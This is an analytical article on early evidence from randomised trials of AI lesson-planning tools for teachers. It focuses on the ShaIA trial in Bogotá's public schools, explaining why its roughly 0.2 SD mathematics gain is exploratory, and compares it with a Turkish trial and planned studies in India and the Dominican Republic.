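Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, report preliminary results from public schools in low-income areas of Bogotá. They tested ShaIA, a lesson planner from the Colombian company Mentu, with mathematics teachers in grades 6 to 9.

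Before ShaIA writes a plan, the teacher sets the learning objectives and selects features of the class, such as whether it includes migrants or pupils with disabilities. ShaIA then lists 35 factors that can affect learning in mathematics. The teacher picks the 10 to 15 that matter most and chooses a teaching strategy for each, such as presenting an idea in several ways or anticipating different solutions. ShaIA builds these strategies into its lesson plans, activities and other resources. Its advice follows an approach called "math mindsets", which emphasises understanding, creativity and confidence over mechanical practice.

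Teachers also received training through an opening session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars. The workshops took them through complete lesson plans made with ShaIA. Attendance at the training was around 51%, and fewer than a third of the teachers reached the intended minimum of 70%. About 76% of teachers in the schools with access used the platform at least once, and those who did averaged about nine uses.

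Innovations for Poverty Action, which supports the trial, reports in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* that before the programme began in August 2025, pupils in schools assigned to ShaIA answered 31.8% of questions correctly, compared with 32.1% in the other schools. By November, the shares were 34.8% and 31.6%.

The trial's registry entry, also titled *Complementing Teachers* (2026), describes a test of 18 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The November gap of 3.2 percentage points is a little over half a question on this test. Pure guessing would produce a score of 25%, so both groups were only slightly above chance. If pupils guess many answers, the scores are noisy and a real difference is harder to detect.

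The gap is about 0.2 SD in the researchers' preferred analysis. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales compare this with an average effect of about 0.1 SD across more than 700 randomised evaluations of education programmes. The gain was mostly in probability and statistics (0.25 SD) and problem-solving (0.27 SD), while scores for reasoning and communication hardly changed. Each of these scores is based on only some of the 18 questions, so the differences between them are less certain than the overall result.

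### Why the Bogotá result is exploratory

The trial's original design was stronger than the comparison available so far. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales sorted 158 eligible schools into 52 blocks of similar schools, then randomly chose which schools in each block would be offered ShaIA. Each school with the tool could then be compared with a similar school without it.

Participation was voluntary, however, and some schools declined the offer. Some comparison schools then received the tool instead, which undid the random assignment in their blocks. Of the schools, 90 were in blocks where assignment went as planned, 41 were in blocks where a chosen school declined, and 27 were in blocks where a comparison school received the tool.

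Only 29 schools took the November tests, 15 with ShaIA and 14 without, because the school year was about to end and visits were hard to schedule. The researchers did not pick these schools at random or in matching pairs. Only eight of the 29 were in a block where both a school with ShaIA and a comparison school took the test. Just one of those blocks, with two schools, had followed the original plan.

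The results depend heavily on which schools the analysis compares. A positive gap in the table means pupils in schools with ShaIA scored higher. All the November figures take account of pupils' backgrounds and their schools' earlier scores.

| Comparison | Schools that supply it | Gap in August | Gap in November | p-value in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All schools except those in blocks where a comparison school got the tool | 28 | −0.03 SD | +0.21 SD | 0.06 |
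| Only schools in blocks that followed the plan | 20 | −0.11 SD | +0.13 SD | 0.31 |
| Within blocks, including those where a chosen school declined | 8 | +0.11 SD | +0.52 SD | 0.12 |
| Within blocks that followed the plan | 2 | +0.30 SD | +0.78 SD | 0.33 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if ShaIA made no difference. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, and none of the four comparisons has one. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales describe the estimate of about 0.2 SD as statistically distinguishable from zero. That holds under a less demanding test, but the p-values in the table come from a method better suited to a small number of schools.

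The reported effect of 0.4 SD comes from the within-block comparison of eight schools, where the gap grew by 0.41 SD, from 0.11 SD in August to 0.52 SD in November. The last row depends almost entirely on two schools, whose results could have diverged for many reasons, such as a new head of mathematics. The researchers treat the within-block figures as upper bounds, although their abstract gives the effect as "around 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations". The lower figure, 0.2 SD, summarizes the evidence better.

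Even that figure may be too high. Schools that declined ShaIA left the experiment, so in their blocks only willing schools used the tool, while the comparison schools had never had to decide. Willing schools may have had more energetic heads or teachers. When the analysis includes only blocks that followed the plan, the November gap shrinks from 0.21 to 0.13 SD, or to 0.06 SD without adjustments for background and earlier scores. The drop could be due to chance in so small a sample, but it is consistent with willingness explaining part of the gap.

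Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales compared the 29 tested schools with the others and found few differences in characteristics such as size and past exam results. That is reassuring, but administrative records don't measure things like commitment to the programme, and the schools with ShaIA that found time for a test might also have been the most committed.

The preferred comparison also departs from the registered design, which calls for comparisons within blocks, but the researchers had little choice because so few blocks were complete. Their analysis plan, *Complementing Teachers* (2025), is dated 10 December 2025, and they registered the trial in January 2026. Both dates fall after the November tests but before the final ones, so the plan protects better against selective reporting of the final results than of the November results.

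The final tests were due before the end of November 2026, and funding was in place to collect data in 69 schools and from about 6,000 pupils. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?* gives late 2026 as the date for results. Teachers will have had the tool for about a year by then, and a random sample of schools should provide a much fairer comparison.

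### Do the two trials contradict each other?

The trials differ in almost everything that could affect their results.

| | Turkey | Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Private middle and high schools | Public secondary schools in low-income areas |
| Subjects | Several | Mathematics |
| Tool | Assistant that answers teachers' prompts | Planner that has teachers describe the class first |
| Support for teachers | Weekly usage reminders for some | Workshops, school visits and webinars |
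| Comparison group | Free to use other AI tools | No access to ShaIA |
| Time before the tests | Ten weeks | About three months at most |
| General level of scores | Very high | Slightly above guessing |
| Average achievement | No significant change | About +0.2 SD, preliminary |
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.11 SD | Not reported |

The two trials conflict less than they appear to. Achievement is the only outcome both have reported, and the margin of error in Bogotá runs from roughly no effect to about 0.4 SD. A small positive effect in both places would fit the data. Pupils in Bogotá could also have learned more mathematics but enjoyed it less. The final results may not show whether this happened, because the listed outcomes include pupils' plans for further study but not their enjoyment of lessons.

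If the difference in achievement is real, the training may well explain it. Schools in Bogotá received ShaIA and the training as a package, while comparison schools received neither. Workshops and school visits might have improved teaching without any AI. Most of the budget also went to human support, which cost $6.94 of the $9.14 spent per pupil. Access to the platform cost the other $2.20. The trial did not test what happens when a school system buys only the licence.

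Innovations for Poverty Action reports better results in schools where teachers used ShaIA more and participated more actively in the training. But schools chose their own level of involvement, so the more involved ones may already have had more motivated teachers. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales tried to correct for this by using only the variation in attendance that came from the random assignment. They estimated that full attendance would raise scores by about 0.4 SD compared with none, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

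Another possible explanation is the tool's design. ShaIA makes teachers consider who is in the class and which strategies to use before they see a plan, whereas a teacher in Turkey could ask for a finished worksheet straight away. ShaIA would be the better design by Kirschner's argument, because teachers still do some of the thinking. But picking factors from a list takes much less thought than planning a lesson, and ShaIA then writes most of the plan.

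It's also unclear what changed in Bogotá's classrooms. Teachers in both groups reported much the same planning time, classroom organisation and lesson structure as before. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb suggest in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that the value of a time-saving tool probably depends on whether teachers spend the freed time on things like discussion and individual help. Freed time can't easily explain the early gain in Bogotá, since planning time stayed about the same. Better plans could have improved lessons in ways a survey doesn't capture, or the gain may be partly chance.

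The teachers' circumstances may also matter. Bogotá's mathematics teachers averaged 20 years of experience, and most had postgraduate degrees or specialisations in mathematics, but they often lacked good digital resources. Such teachers may be able to judge a generated plan well and have much to gain from new material. In that respect they resemble the stronger teachers in Turkey, whose pupils showed no reliable harm. Teachers in a private school chain with very high exam results may already have had good material, so generated worksheets could more easily replace something better.

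Ready-made content doesn't always weaken teaching. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales cite a programme in Pakistan that provided short video lessons and raised achievement by around 0.3 SD. Whether such material helps probably depends on its quality, how teachers use it and what it replaces.

Trial length is a less likely explanation, because both trials measured effects after a few months at most. The subject taught could play a part, since a teacher's stories and humour may matter more in literature than in algebra. Neither trial can test this, because the Turkish figures combine several subjects and the Bogotá figures cover only mathematics.

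### Who gains and who loses

Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales expected ShaIA to especially help less effective teachers, because they often lack feedback and support. The Turkish trial found the reverse for its own tool. The Bogotá researchers plan to compare results by teachers' age, gender and prior knowledge of AI, but not by their prior performance, so these comparisons won't directly test the Turkish finding.

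They also expected larger gains for girls and migrant pupils, who tend to score lower in mathematics. Boys outscored girls by 2.09 percentage points in schools without ShaIA and by 1.26 points in schools with it. Innovations for Poverty Action calls this the most notable pattern in the early data. The two gaps differ by less than one percentage point, or about 0.15 of a question on the 18-question test, so the difference could easily disappear in the larger final sample.

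A trial of remote tutoring, which Barnard and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence that AI can help weaker instructors. An AI system suggested to tutors how to teach, and pupils learned more, with the largest gains among those whose tutors had lower earlier ratings. Tutors who receive suggestions still do the teaching themselves and may respond better to pupils, while a generated worksheet can replace preparation the teacher would otherwise have done. That could explain why weaker instructors' pupils gained in this trial and lost in the other. But tutoring is different from teaching a whole class, and nobody has compared the two kinds of help with the same teachers.

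Trials in which pupils use a chatbot themselves do not test generated teaching material, and their findings differ. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that this use can damage pupils' skills, but *One Click Away* reports mathematics gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year from a platform with an AI tutor.

More evidence on teachers' use is coming. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026) describes an experiment in government secondary schools in Rajasthan, India, where teachers used a version of ChatGPT matched to the curriculum for classes 7 and 9. Some schools withdrew, and election duty disrupted others. The researchers registered the study only after collecting the data and call its hypotheses exploratory, so it will have some of the same weaknesses as the early Bogotá results.

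A trial in the Dominican Republic should give more precise results. In *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning*, Biehl et al. (2026) plan to assign mathematics teachers in 400 public secondary schools to one of three widely used AI platforms and to measure pupils' results in end-of-year exams. They will also survey teachers about how they teach and use their time, which could help explain any effect on pupils. But every platform comes with training and continuing support, so the trial may show which package works best without showing how much the AI contributes.
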